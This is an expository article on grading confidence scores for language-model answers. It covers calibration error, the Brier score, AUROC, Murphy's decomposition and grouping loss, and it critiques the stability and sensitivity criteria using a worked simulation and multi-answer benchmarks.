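# Stability and sensitivity of confidence scores when a language model's answer changes in wording or meaning

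## Confidence scores for language-model answers and how they are graded

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Its answers to factual questions read just as fluently when they are wrong, so a user gets little warning of a mistake. A confidence estimator is a function that is meant to provide this warning by scoring how likely an answer is to be correct, from 0 to 1. A system built around the model can use the score to withhold a doubtful answer or pass the question to a person.

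Researchers usually grade a confidence estimator by comparing its scores with a record of which answers were right. Two further criteria are stability, which requires equal scores for answers that differ only in wording, and sensitivity, which requires different scores for answers that differ in meaning.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) give an example of why both might matter in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They asked Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, and sampled ten answers. The sample contained three distinct strings: "Convex", which is wrong, and "Concave lens" and "Concave", which are both right and mean the same thing. A score computed from the token probabilities was 0.59 for "Convex", 0.59 for "Concave lens" and 0.82 for "Concave". The score was therefore the same for a wrong answer and a right one, but changed by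 0.23 when the model left out the word "lens".

Xia and colleagues write a confidence estimator as a function f(answer, question, prompt), where the prompt is the instruction that accompanies the question, such as a request to answer in as few words as possible. Tests of prompt robustness change only the wording of the instruction, while tests of stability or sensitivity change only the answer. An estimator need not use all three arguments. One that ignores the answer produces a question-only score, which is the same for "Convex" as for "Concave".

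### Kinds of estimator

Sequence likelihood, the score in the lens example, uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. Xia and colleagues add up the logarithms of these probabilities and divide by the number of tokens, which amounts to taking a geometric mean. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) note in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* that without the division, longer answers score lower simply because they are long. Their version skips the division and rescales the scores using the lowest and highest in the evaluation set. An answer's score then depends on which other answers are in the set, so f strictly needs that set as a fourth argument.

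Platt scaling passes the sequence likelihood s through an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))). The parameters a and b are fitted to training answers already marked right or wrong. If a is positive, the curve changes the values but keeps their order.

P(True) comes from a second query to the same model. The query shows the question with the proposed answer and asks the model to choose "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of both options. Xia and colleagues also use a further query for verbalized confidence, in which the model states its confidence as a number or as a phrase from a fixed list. They convert the phrases to numbers, such as 0.7 for "Likely" and 0.5 for "About Even".

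SAPLMA and P(IK) both use the model's internal state, the vector of numbers that the model computes at each token. SAPLMA is a small neural network that reads the state at the last token of the answer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a linear classifier that reads the state at the last token of the question, before any answer exists, and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Calib1 is a separate text classifier, trained on marked examples to predict whether an answer is correct from the text of the question and answer alone.

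Methods based on agreement among samples assume that a model that keeps giving the same answer is probably sure of it. Hobelsberger and colleagues draw several answers, measure how similar each pair is in meaning, and take the mean, which scores the question as a whole rather than any one answer. They also test a combined method, CoCoA, which measures how dissimilar one answer is to the other samples and multiplies that dissimilarity by the answer's negative log-likelihood, so the score can differ from answer to answer. Xia and colleagues leave agreement methods out of their tests because their own measures already compare several samples. They add that an agreement method could easily give equal scores to two contradictory answers that appear equally often.

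The following scores are those that Xia and colleagues report for the lens question.

| Estimator | Computed from | "Convex" (wrong) | "Concave lens" (right) | "Concave" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities of the answer | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, through a fitted curve | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" in a second query | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
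| Verbalized confidence | The model's own statement | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | Internal state at the end of the answer | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| P(IK) | Internal state at the end of the question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Calib1 | Text of question and answer | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The scores for the same correct answer, "Concave lens", range from 0.00 to 0.90. This is a single question, chosen as an illustration, so it proves little about any estimator.

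Xia and colleagues tested ten estimators. The other three are boosted probability, the attention score and the hidden score. Boosted probability is a variant of sequence likelihood that accounts for which tokens dominate the distribution. The attention and hidden scores each reduce the computations of one layer, about 70% of the way through the model, to a single number. A curve fitted on graded answers then converts that number to a confidence.

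### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Six answers with invented scores are enough to work through the usual grades. Three of them answer question A and three answer question B.

| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | yes |
| A2 | 0.8 | yes |
| A3 | 0.7 | no |
| B1 | 0.4 | yes |
| B2 | 0.3 | no |
| B3 | 0.2 | no |

An estimator is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence c, a share c is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from that ideal. Since a test set seldom contains many answers with exactly the same score, evaluators sort the answers into bins of similar score and compute

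Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence score and measures how far the scores are from the share of answers that are correct: ECE = Σ over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in the bin − mean score in the bin|.

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. Suppose six answers are split into two bins, one for scores above 0.5 and one for scores below. The upper bin has a mean score of 0.8 and two of its three answers are correct, a gap of 0.133. The lower bin has a mean score of 0.3 and one of its three answers is correct, a gap of 0.033. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.083.

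ECE depends a good deal on the choice of bins. Ten bins of width 0.1 would leave each of the six answers alone in its bin, and the ECE of the same scores would be 0.35. This effect is smaller in larger test sets, but papers still use different bins. Hobelsberger and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Xia and colleagues use bins that hold equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between the two papers mean little.

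The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between score and outcome,

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the score of answer i, aᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and N is the number of answers. In the example the squared distances are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.17. Again lower is better. Suppose that an answer has probability p of being correct. A short derivation gives the expected squared distance for a score c as (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c equals p. No other score can do better on average than the true probability, and statisticians call a grade with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE lacks the property, since trivial estimators can also bring it to its minimum.

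AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is whether correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones. The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a threshold against the share of incorrect answers that do, for every possible threshold. Hobelsberger and colleagues give an equivalent interpretation that is easier to compute by hand. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance. The six answers form nine pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except B1 against A3, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

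Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay fixed while calibration changes. Xia and colleagues found that Platt scaling lowered the ECE of sequence likelihood from 0.28 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and left its AUROC at 0.70. An estimator can also do poorly on both calibration and ranking, for example when a model claims near-certainty on almost every answer, which leaves little room to rank them. Hobelsberger and colleagues asked a small Llama model for its confidence on school mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65.1% of its answers were correct, and the AUROC was 0.55.

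All of these grades require every answer to be labelled right or wrong. In open-ended question answering, labelling takes judgement because a correct answer may be worded differently from the reference answer. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare each answer with the reference, then checked a sample of 200 judgements against those of two human annotators. GPT-4o agreed with one annotator on 93% of them and with the other on 90%. The annotators agreed with each other on 93%, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. Labelling is even harder when questions are ambiguous or their answers change over time.

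The grades also pool the answers to all questions. In the invented example, five of the nine AUROC pairs compare an answer to question A with an answer to question B, including the only pair in the wrong order. Within each question, the estimator orders the answers perfectly. The share of cross-question pairs grows quickly with the number of questions. If a test has 1,000 questions with ten answers each, and half of all the answers are correct, there are 25 million pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. At most 25,000 of them, or one in a thousand, concern the same question. If evaluators grade only one answer per question, there are no same-question pairs. A pooled AUROC can therefore provide very little information about how the score differs between answers to the same question.

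### Meaning groups

To study that movement, evaluators need to distinguish changes in meaning from changes in wording. They do this by sorting the sampled answers into meaning groups, which are sets of answers to one question that mean the same thing. The answers to the lens question form two groups, one containing "Convex" and the other containing "Concave lens" and "Concave".

One way to sort answers is by two-way entailment, which Xia and colleagues trace to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's "Semantic uncertainty" (2023). One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question. "A plano-concave lens" (flat on one side) entails "a concave lens", but the reverse does not hold because a concave lens may curve inwards on both sides, so the two answers fall into different groups. In practice, a classifier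 trained on pairs of sentences tests for entailment. Hobelsberger and colleagues use this type of classifier in their agreement method, but they keep its probability as a graded measure of similarity instead of sorting answers into same and different.

Xia and colleagues use GPT-4o to group answers by meaning. They give it the question and all ten sampled answers, and instruct it to ignore phrasing, length, filler words and expressions of certainty, so an answer that begins with "I'm pretty sure" belongs in the same group as the same answer without the hedge. Sorting all ten at once avoids a problem with comparing them in pairs, where A can match B and B can match C but A not match C, which leaves no consistent grouping. Both methods make mistakes, which carry over into any measure that relies on the groups.

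### The two criteria and where they come from

Stability requires that answers in the same meaning group get equal or nearly equal confidence, and sensitivity requires that answers in different groups get different confidence. Xia and colleagues argue that answers with the same meaning are right or wrong together, so nothing justifies a difference in their confidence. Answers with different meanings may differ in their chances of being right, and the score should reflect that. On the lens question, sequence likelihood violates both requirements, while P(IK) satisfies stability but not sensitivity because it gives every answer 0.90.

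Neither criterion refers to correctness, so an evaluator can check them without reference answers, which Xia and colleagues consider an advantage where labels are expensive or unreliable. This avoids only part of the expense, because the evaluator still has to sample several answers to each question and pay for a judge to group them. The results then depend on which answers the judge treats as the same, rather than on reference answers.

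Xia and colleagues introduced the criteria under these names, alongside prompt robustness, in a preprint of January 2026 and later replaced the preprint with a larger version. The current text, the third version, dates from 22 May 2026 or later, because it cites a web page consulted on that day. It covers 11 language models and four English question-answering datasets, with 1,000 test questions from each. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, to which two of the authors belong, lists the paper under UncertaiNLP, a workshop on uncertainty in language processing at the EMNLP 2026 conference in Budapest. The workshop is scheduled for 29 October 2026, according to UncertaiNLP's call for papers, *The 3rd Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP @ EMNLP 2026* (2026).

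## What a constant score and a random score show about calibration

Xia and colleagues support the two criteria with a simulation. It uses invented questions with a known chance of a correct answer, with no language model or text, so the grade each estimator should get can be calculated by hand. An estimator that ignores the answers completely is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83.

### The simulation

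The simulation covers 100,000 questions. For each question, it draws a probability p uniformly between 0 and 1, then generates ten answers, each correct with probability p. An easy question with p = 0.9 will typically have nine correct answers, and a hard one with p = 0.1 will typically have one.

Four estimators score the answers. The oracle gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one. The question-only score gives all ten answers to a question that question's p. The fixed score gives every answer in the dataset 0.5, the average of p. The random score is drawn separately for each answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct, and is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

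| Estimator | ECE (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | A-STB (higher is better) | A-SST (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question-only, p | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A-STB and A-SST are the paper's measures of stability and sensitivity. A-STB is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores in each question's largest meaning group, averaged over the questions, so it is 1 when all the answers in each of those groups get the same score. The oracle's perfect sensitivity depends on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, and that all incorrect answers mean the same thing as each other. The paper's formula for A-STB gives about 0.67 for the random score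 in this set-up, not the published 0.72, but the gap is too small to affect the argument.

### Deriving the grades

Xia and colleagues report these results without derivations, but the ECE, Brier and AUROC columns follow from a little algebra.

The fixed score of 0.5 always differs from the outcome by 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.25. Every correct answer ties with every incorrect one, so the AUROC is 1/2. The ECE is 0 because every answer has a score of 0.5 and half of the answers are correct.

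For the question-only score, take a question with chance p. An answer to it is correct with probability p, at a squared distance of (1 − p)², and incorrect with probability 1 − p, at a squared distance of p². The expected squared distance is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

and its average over all values of p is

∫ p(1 − p) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or 0.17.

By construction, a fraction p of the answers with score p are correct, so the true ECE is exactly 0. The published 0.01 presumably comes from estimating the error with bins on a finite sample.

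The AUROC needs one more step. Correct answers come more often from easy questions, so p has density 2p among correct answers and 2(1 − p) among incorrect ones. The chance that a randomly chosen incorrect answer has a score below p is then 2p − p². Averaging this over the correct answers gives

AUROC = ∫ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6, or 0.83.

The squared difference between the random score and the outcome is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 1/3, so the Brier score is 1/3. Of the answers that score 1, most belong to easy questions, and ∫p² dp ÷ ∫p dp = 2/3 of all answers with that score are correct, which is 1/3 below the score. Similarly, a third of the answers that score 0 are correct, which is 1/3 above the score. Both gaps are 1/3, so the ECE is also 1/3.

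A correct answer gets a random score of 1 with probability 2/3, and an incorrect answer gets one with probability 1/3. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer therefore scores higher 4/9 of the time and ties another 4/9. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. This is well above chance, although for any given question the score is independent of whether an answer is correct. The whole advantage comes from easy questions, which produce more correct answers and more scores of 1.

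These calculations do not use the number of answers per question. An evaluator who collected only one answer to each question would get the same grades, and could not see that the question-only score stays the same for different answers to the same question.

### Two kinds of constant score

Xia and colleagues call the question-only score the "constant" estimator and the fixed score the "prior" estimator. The two are easy to confuse because both are constant in some sense. The fixed score is one number for the whole dataset, so it gives no information about any particular question or answer. The question-only score is one number per question, which gives a great deal of information about which questions the model can answer but none about which of its answers to a question is right.

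How much this matters depends on what a system does with the score. Suppose a system must withhold half of all answers and keeps those with the highest scores. With the question-only score, it keeps the answers to questions where p is above 0.5, and 75% of them are correct. Suppose instead that the system must choose one of the ten answers to each question. The question-only score gives all ten the same value, so the system chooses at random, and 50% of its choices are correct. The oracle would find a correct answer whenever the ten include one. The chance that all ten are wrong is (1 − p)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 across questions, so the oracle would succeed on 10/11 of them, or 91%. The following table extends this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, to all four estimators.

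| Estimator | Correct among the half of answers it keeps | Correct when it chooses one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 91% |
| Question-only, p | 75% | 50% |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that a method is uninformative in practice if its confidence is random or stays the same whatever the answer. That is right for choosing among answers, but too strong for deciding whether to withhold one. A system that passes difficult questions to a person could make good use of a score that depends only on the question, such as P(IK).

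The simulated question-only score has access to the true p, which a real one would not, so no score that depends on the question alone could do better in this set-up. Its AUROC of 0.83 also depends on how widely difficulty varies. If p were 0.5 for every question, the question-only score would be identical to the fixed score, with an AUROC of 0.50. If every p were either 0 or 1, all ten answers to a question would be right or wrong together, and the question-only score would be identical to the oracle. The simulation shows that an estimator can get good results without using the answers, but only tests on language models can show whether actual estimators do so.

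### Murphy's decomposition

Weather forecasters knew of this problem long before language models existed. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Bröcker (2008) observes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that an event's long-run frequency is always a reliable forecast of it (meteorologists say "reliable" for calibrated), but that few people would call it informative.

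The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to measure the two qualities separately. His paper *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into three terms:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, sort the answers by score, so that all answers with the same score are together. Then

reliability = Σ over scores of (share of answers with that score) × (share correct among them − score)²,

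resolution = Σ over scores of (share of answers with that score) × (share correct among them − share correct overall)²,

uncertainty = (share correct overall) × (1 − share correct overall).

Reliability is similar to the ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the scores separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are correct, so it is the same for every estimator. In the simulation, half of the answers are correct, so uncertainty is 1/4. The other two terms follow from the shares derived above.

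| Estimator | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Question-only, p | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 1/9 | 1/36 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Three of the four estimators have perfect reliability, and their resolution ranges from nothing to the maximum. Calibration alone cannot tell them apart.

The decomposition also shows exactly how much resolution the question-only score misses. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its variance is the oracle's resolution, 1/4. The law of total variance splits this into a part between questions and a part within them. The part between questions is the variance of p, which is 1/12 when p is drawn uniformly. The part within questions is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. The question-only score captures all of the first part and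 none of the second, so it misses two thirds of the available resolution.

These proportions depend on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The share of resolution that lies between questions equals the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same question, which is 1/3 in the simulation. The correlation would be higher for a real model that usually repeats the same answer, so a question-only score would miss less of the resolution.

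#### What recalibration can repair

The random score contains more information than the fixed 0.5 but has a worse Brier score because its values are too extreme. Only two thirds of the answers that score 1 are correct. Zhu and Ebert, who specialize in checking weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Here, the correction replaces each 1 with 2/3 and each 0 with 1/3. The ECE then falls from 1/3 to 0, and the Brier score falls from 1/3 to 2/9, or 0.22, which is better than the fixed score's 0.25. The AUROC stays at 2/3 because the order has not changed. A low ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence about an estimator, since even random draws that ignore the answer can achieve it.

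Bröcker proves a result that explains why the random score has less resolution than the question-only score. He calls one forecast sufficient for another if adding randomness to the first can statistically reproduce the second. A sufficient forecast has at least as much resolution as the one it can reproduce. The question-only score is sufficient for the random score because anyone who knows p can produce the random score by tossing a coin weighted by p. Their resolutions are 1/12 and 1/36, respectively. Bröcker also shows that every strictly proper scoring rule has a decomposition like Murphy's, so the gap between calibration and information also arises with scoring rules that don't use squared distances.

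#### Choosing a fairer baseline

Pooling easy and difficult questions is like pooling wet and dry places in meteorology. Hamill and Juras, in *Measuring forecast skill*, propose that many measures overstate a forecast's skill when the base rate of an event varies among the samples. Suppose that it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% of days in another, and that a forecaster always announces each town's own rate. The forecasts never distinguish one day from another in the same town. Pooled over both towns, however, they have a Brier score of 0.09, against 0.25 for announcing 50% everywhere, and an AUROC of 0.90. The question-only score is equivalent to these forecasts, with questions in place of towns and answers in place of days.

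The remedy is to compare a forecast with a more demanding reference than the overall base rate. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that resolution equals the Brier score of a reference forecast minus the tested forecast's Brier score after recalibration. Murphy's version uses the overall base rate as the reference. Siegert argues that this is often a poor choice and that evaluators may use any forecast that would be easily available if the tested one were not.

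He illustrates the difference with three-month-ahead forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009. Because temperature is continuous, he uses an extension of the Brier score to continuous quantities, measured in degrees. The resolution was 0.079 degrees when the reference was the historical distribution of temperatures. It was 0.043 degrees when the reference was a simple model that predicts each summer from the one before, and so picks up some of the warming trend. Nearly half of the resolution measured against the historical distribution could therefore be obtained without the forecasting system.

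The question-only score could serve as the reference for language models. In the simulation, its resolution would then be 0 and the oracle's would be 1/6, so an estimator would get credit only for what it adds to the question-only score. The true p of a real question is unknown, but a trained predictor such as P(IK) could estimate it. The weaker the predictor, the more credit an estimator could still get for recognising easy questions.

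### Grouping loss

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and it penalises the question-only score, which gets 0.17 where the oracle gets 0. An evaluator still needs another measure, because the Brier score alone doesn't show how much of that 0.17 comes from poor probabilities and how much from the unpredictability of the task. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could have the best possible probabilities for an inherently unpredictable task, or poor probabilities for a predictable one.

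They study errors that cancel out among cases with the same score. In their example, a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could consist of two equal subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The average is 60%, so the calibration is perfect, but 0.6 is the wrong probability for everyone.

Grouping loss measures this kind of error. Let S be the score, and let Q be the true probability of a positive outcome given all the features that the classifier could use. Let C be the average of Q among cases with the same score. With Y for the outcome, 1 or 0, the expected Brier score is

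E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E(Q − Y)².

The terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. Calibration loss is the same quantity as Murphy's reliability, so comparing the two formulas shows that grouping loss and irreducible loss together equal uncertainty minus resolution. For the question-only score, their sum is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, which equals the within-question resolution that the score does not capture.

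Whether this 1/6 is grouping loss or irreducible loss depends on which features count as available. If the estimator can use only the question, then Q is p, the score is already the best possible, and the whole 1/6 is irreducible. If it can also use the answer, then Q is normally 1 or 0, because the question and answer together settle whether the answer is correct, and the whole 1/6 is grouping loss. For example, on a question with p = 0.6, six correct and four incorrect answers out of ten would all receive a score of 0.6, and their true probabilities would have a variance of 0.24 around that score. Calling the question-only score deficient therefore means assuming that a confidence estimator should use the answer, and evaluating estimators by their sensitivity builds in that assumption.

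#### Estimating what calibration hides

Q is unknown in practice because each case has only one outcome, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort the cases into bins by score and use half of the data to fit a decision tree, which divides each bin into regions according to the network's internal representation of the case. On the other half, they measure the share of positive outcomes in each region. If a bin with an average of 0.7 contains two equal regions with shares of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance between them is 0.01, which counts towards the grouping loss. The estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out variation within regions.

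The procedure needs two corrections, because small regions differ by chance and wide bins mix cases with different scores. For the question-only score, p has a variance of 1/1200, or about 0.0008, within a bin of width 0.1, and without a correction this variance would be counted as grouping loss.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on unusual renditions of familiar objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Most had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. The researchers found little or none on ordinary photographs of the kind used in training. Similarly, a language model that assigned topics to questions showed grouping loss on five topics absent from its training, but no evidence of it on the five it was trained on. In these tests, good calibration therefore concealed more grouping loss on unfamiliar data than on data like the training set.

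Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the idea to confidence scores for language-model answers. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored each answer by its agreement with the model's other sampled answers. The scores were close to calibrated overall. They were satisfactory for Americans and French people separately, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

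The estimated grouping loss for these birth dates was nevertheless only 0.002. Chen and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.0003 to 0.096 across all the models, methods and types of question they tested. Some of their Brier scores are above 1, so they evidently use a version that runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, the question-only score's hidden 1/6 would be 0.33. The estimates may be low partly because they are lower bounds and because a minority whose scores are far off adds little to an average.

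A more important reason not to compare the numbers directly is that Chen and colleagues look for variation among questions. They group questions by the popularity or nationality of the person asked about, and their decision tree takes the model's representation of the query as input, so neither method can separate two answers to the same question. Their remedy, reconfidencing, is to calibrate the scores separately in each group. It can help an estimator that is overconfident about obscure people, but it would not improve the question-only score in the simulation, which is already calibrated for every question and therefore for every group of questions. That score's grouping loss appears only when the evaluator divides the answers to a single question.

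## Sensitivity: different confidence for answers that differ in meaning

Sensitivity concerns the scores of answers in different meaning groups. Xia and colleagues define it almost as the mirror image of stability. Take any two meaning groups among the sampled answers to a question, an answer y from one and an answer y′ from the other. An estimator f is sensitive if, for every such pair,

|f(y, question, prompt) − f(y′, question, prompt)| > ε.

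The tolerance ε also appears in the definition of stability, where it is the largest gap allowed within a group. Xia and colleagues do not give it a value. An estimator fails the sensitivity definition if even one pair of answers with different meanings has scores too close together.

### How A-SST works

The published measure is more lenient. For each question, it compares only the meaning group with the most answers and the one with the fewest, and it records the size of the gap instead of checking it against a threshold. Let Δ(G, H) be the average absolute difference between a score in group G and a score in group H, taken over all pairs:

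Δ(G, H) = Σ over y in G and y′ in H of |c(y) − c(y′)| ÷ (answers in G × answers in H),

where c(y) is the confidence in answer y. Then

A-SST = average over questions of |Δ(largest, smallest) − Δ(largest, largest)|.

The second term is the typical difference within the largest group. Subtracting it is meant to prevent an estimator from being rated as sensitive merely because its scores vary widely whenever the wording changes. The measure excludes questions whose sampled answers all mean the same thing, because they have no second group.

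Suppose the largest group has three answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the smallest has two with scores of 0.4 and 0.2. The six differences between the groups are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.5. Within the largest group, the formula uses nine pairs, because it counts each pair in both orders and compares each answer with itself. Four of the differences are 0.1, two are 0.2 and the three self-comparisons are 0, which gives a mean of 0.8/9, or 0.089. The A-SST for this question is therefore 0.5 − 0.089 = 0.411.

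Groups of intermediate size don't affect the A-SST, so it can be low for a single question even when confidence differs widely between answers. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave four different answers to a question about a chess tournament. P(True) was 0.87 for one of them and 0.05 or less for the other three, yet its A-SST was only 0.03, evidently because the answer with 0.87 was in neither the largest nor the smallest group. On average, leaving out the intermediate groups makes little difference. When Xia and colleagues instead compared the largest group with all the remaining answers, the A-SST of P(True) went from 0.228 to 0.227 and that of sequence likelihood from 0.182 to 0.171.

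### The argument and its premise

Xia and colleagues justify both criteria by appealing to the chance that an answer is correct. For sensitivity, they argue: "If the answer is different in meaning, the confidence should be adjusted accordingly."

The argument for stability requires only that answers with the same meaning have the same chance of being correct. Sensitivity requires the converse, that answers with different meanings have different chances. The converse does not follow from the first premise, and it is often false. The word "accordingly" allows an adjustment of zero when the chances happen to be the same, but the definition does not.

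In the simplest counterexample, a model is asked for the capital of France and its samples include "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice". The oracle from the simulation gives "Lyon" and "Nice" the same score of 0 because both are wrong. The oracle is never wrong, but it fails the definition because it gives the same score to two answers that differ in meaning.

The oracle can also do badly on A-SST. It gives every answer in a group the same score, so the term for differences within the largest group is 0. The term for differences between the largest and smallest groups is 1 if only one of them is right and 0 otherwise. The oracle's A-SST is therefore the share of questions on which these two groups differ in correctness. If the ten samples are seven of "Lyon", two of "Paris" and one of "Nice", the measure compares "Lyon" with "Nice", which are both wrong, so the oracle gets 0. An estimator that gave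 1 to the most common answer and 0 to everything else would get 1.00 on the same question, even though it would be fully confident in "Lyon", a wrong answer.

None of this shows in the simulation, where the oracle's A-SST of 1.00 depended on the assumption that all wrong answers to a question mean the same thing. The effect of this assumption is easy to calculate by keeping the right answers in one group but giving each wrong answer its own meaning. In the simulation, the number of right answers among the ten is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

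- With two to nine right answers, the right answers form the largest group and the smallest is a single wrong answer, so the oracle gets 1.
- With one right answer, all ten groups have one member. Two groups picked at random include the right answer a fifth of the time, so the oracle averages 0.2.
- With no right answers, the measure compares two wrong answers and the oracle gets 0.
- With ten right answers there is only one group, and the question drops out.

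The oracle's average over the ten cases that count is (8 + 0.2 + 0)/10 = 0.82. It would fall further if the model tended to repeat its mistakes, because the largest group would then be wrong more often.

### Questions with several right answers

Two answers with different meanings can also both be right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name one person who received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1995. Martin Lewis Perl and Frederick Reines shared the prize, so either name is correct. A model that knows this should be certain of both, but sensitivity requires it to give one a higher confidence score than the other.

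The requirement becomes more damaging as the number of right answers grows. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a question has six right answers, all of which the model samples. The highest score can be at most 1, so the next must be below 0.9, and so on down to the sixth, which must be below 0.5. Under this definition, a sensitive estimator would therefore have to rate at least one right answer as more likely wrong than right, no matter how accurate the model is.

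Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, MACE, to study such questions. Its 12,000 questions cover six subject areas, including awards, political offices and rivers. Each question has one, two, four or six correct answers, with 500 questions of each kind in every area. Most of the facts come from Wikidata, an open database, and human experts checked them and filled in missing answers. To vary the number of correct answers while keeping the kind of knowledge the same, the researchers adjusted a range in the question, such as the years in which people received an award. They tested 15 confidence methods. The following averages are for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

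| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from the answer's token probabilities | 77.6% | 76.4% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Verbalized confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points as the number of correct answers to a question increased from one to six, while agreement among the samples fell by 15.4. An agreement method cannot distinguish a model that alternates between two correct answers, such as Perl and Reines, from one that alternates between a right answer and a wrong one. Token probabilities have a similar weakness because they measure how likely the model is to write an answer, and if six answers are correct, the model has to divide its probability among them.

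The decline brings average P(True) and verbalized confidence closer to the accuracy, because both started far too high. But both still move in the wrong direction, since they are lower on the questions that the model answers better. When Wang and colleagues mixed all four kinds of question, the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.729 to 0.667, and that of the token-probability method fell from 0.809 to 0.738.

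These results show what goes wrong when a method treats different correct answers as competing, as the definition of sensitivity does. They are averages over questions, so they do not measure sensitivity itself. The problem was also worse for the larger model. From questions with one correct answer to questions with six, agreement fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's wider knowledge, which lets it produce more of the correct answers.

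Their remedy is to add up the token-level probabilities of all the sampled answers and use the total as the confidence for the question. This total had an AUROC of 0.767 on the full mixture, compared with 0.753 for agreement, the best existing method. But it is a question-only score, so its A-SST would be exactly 0.

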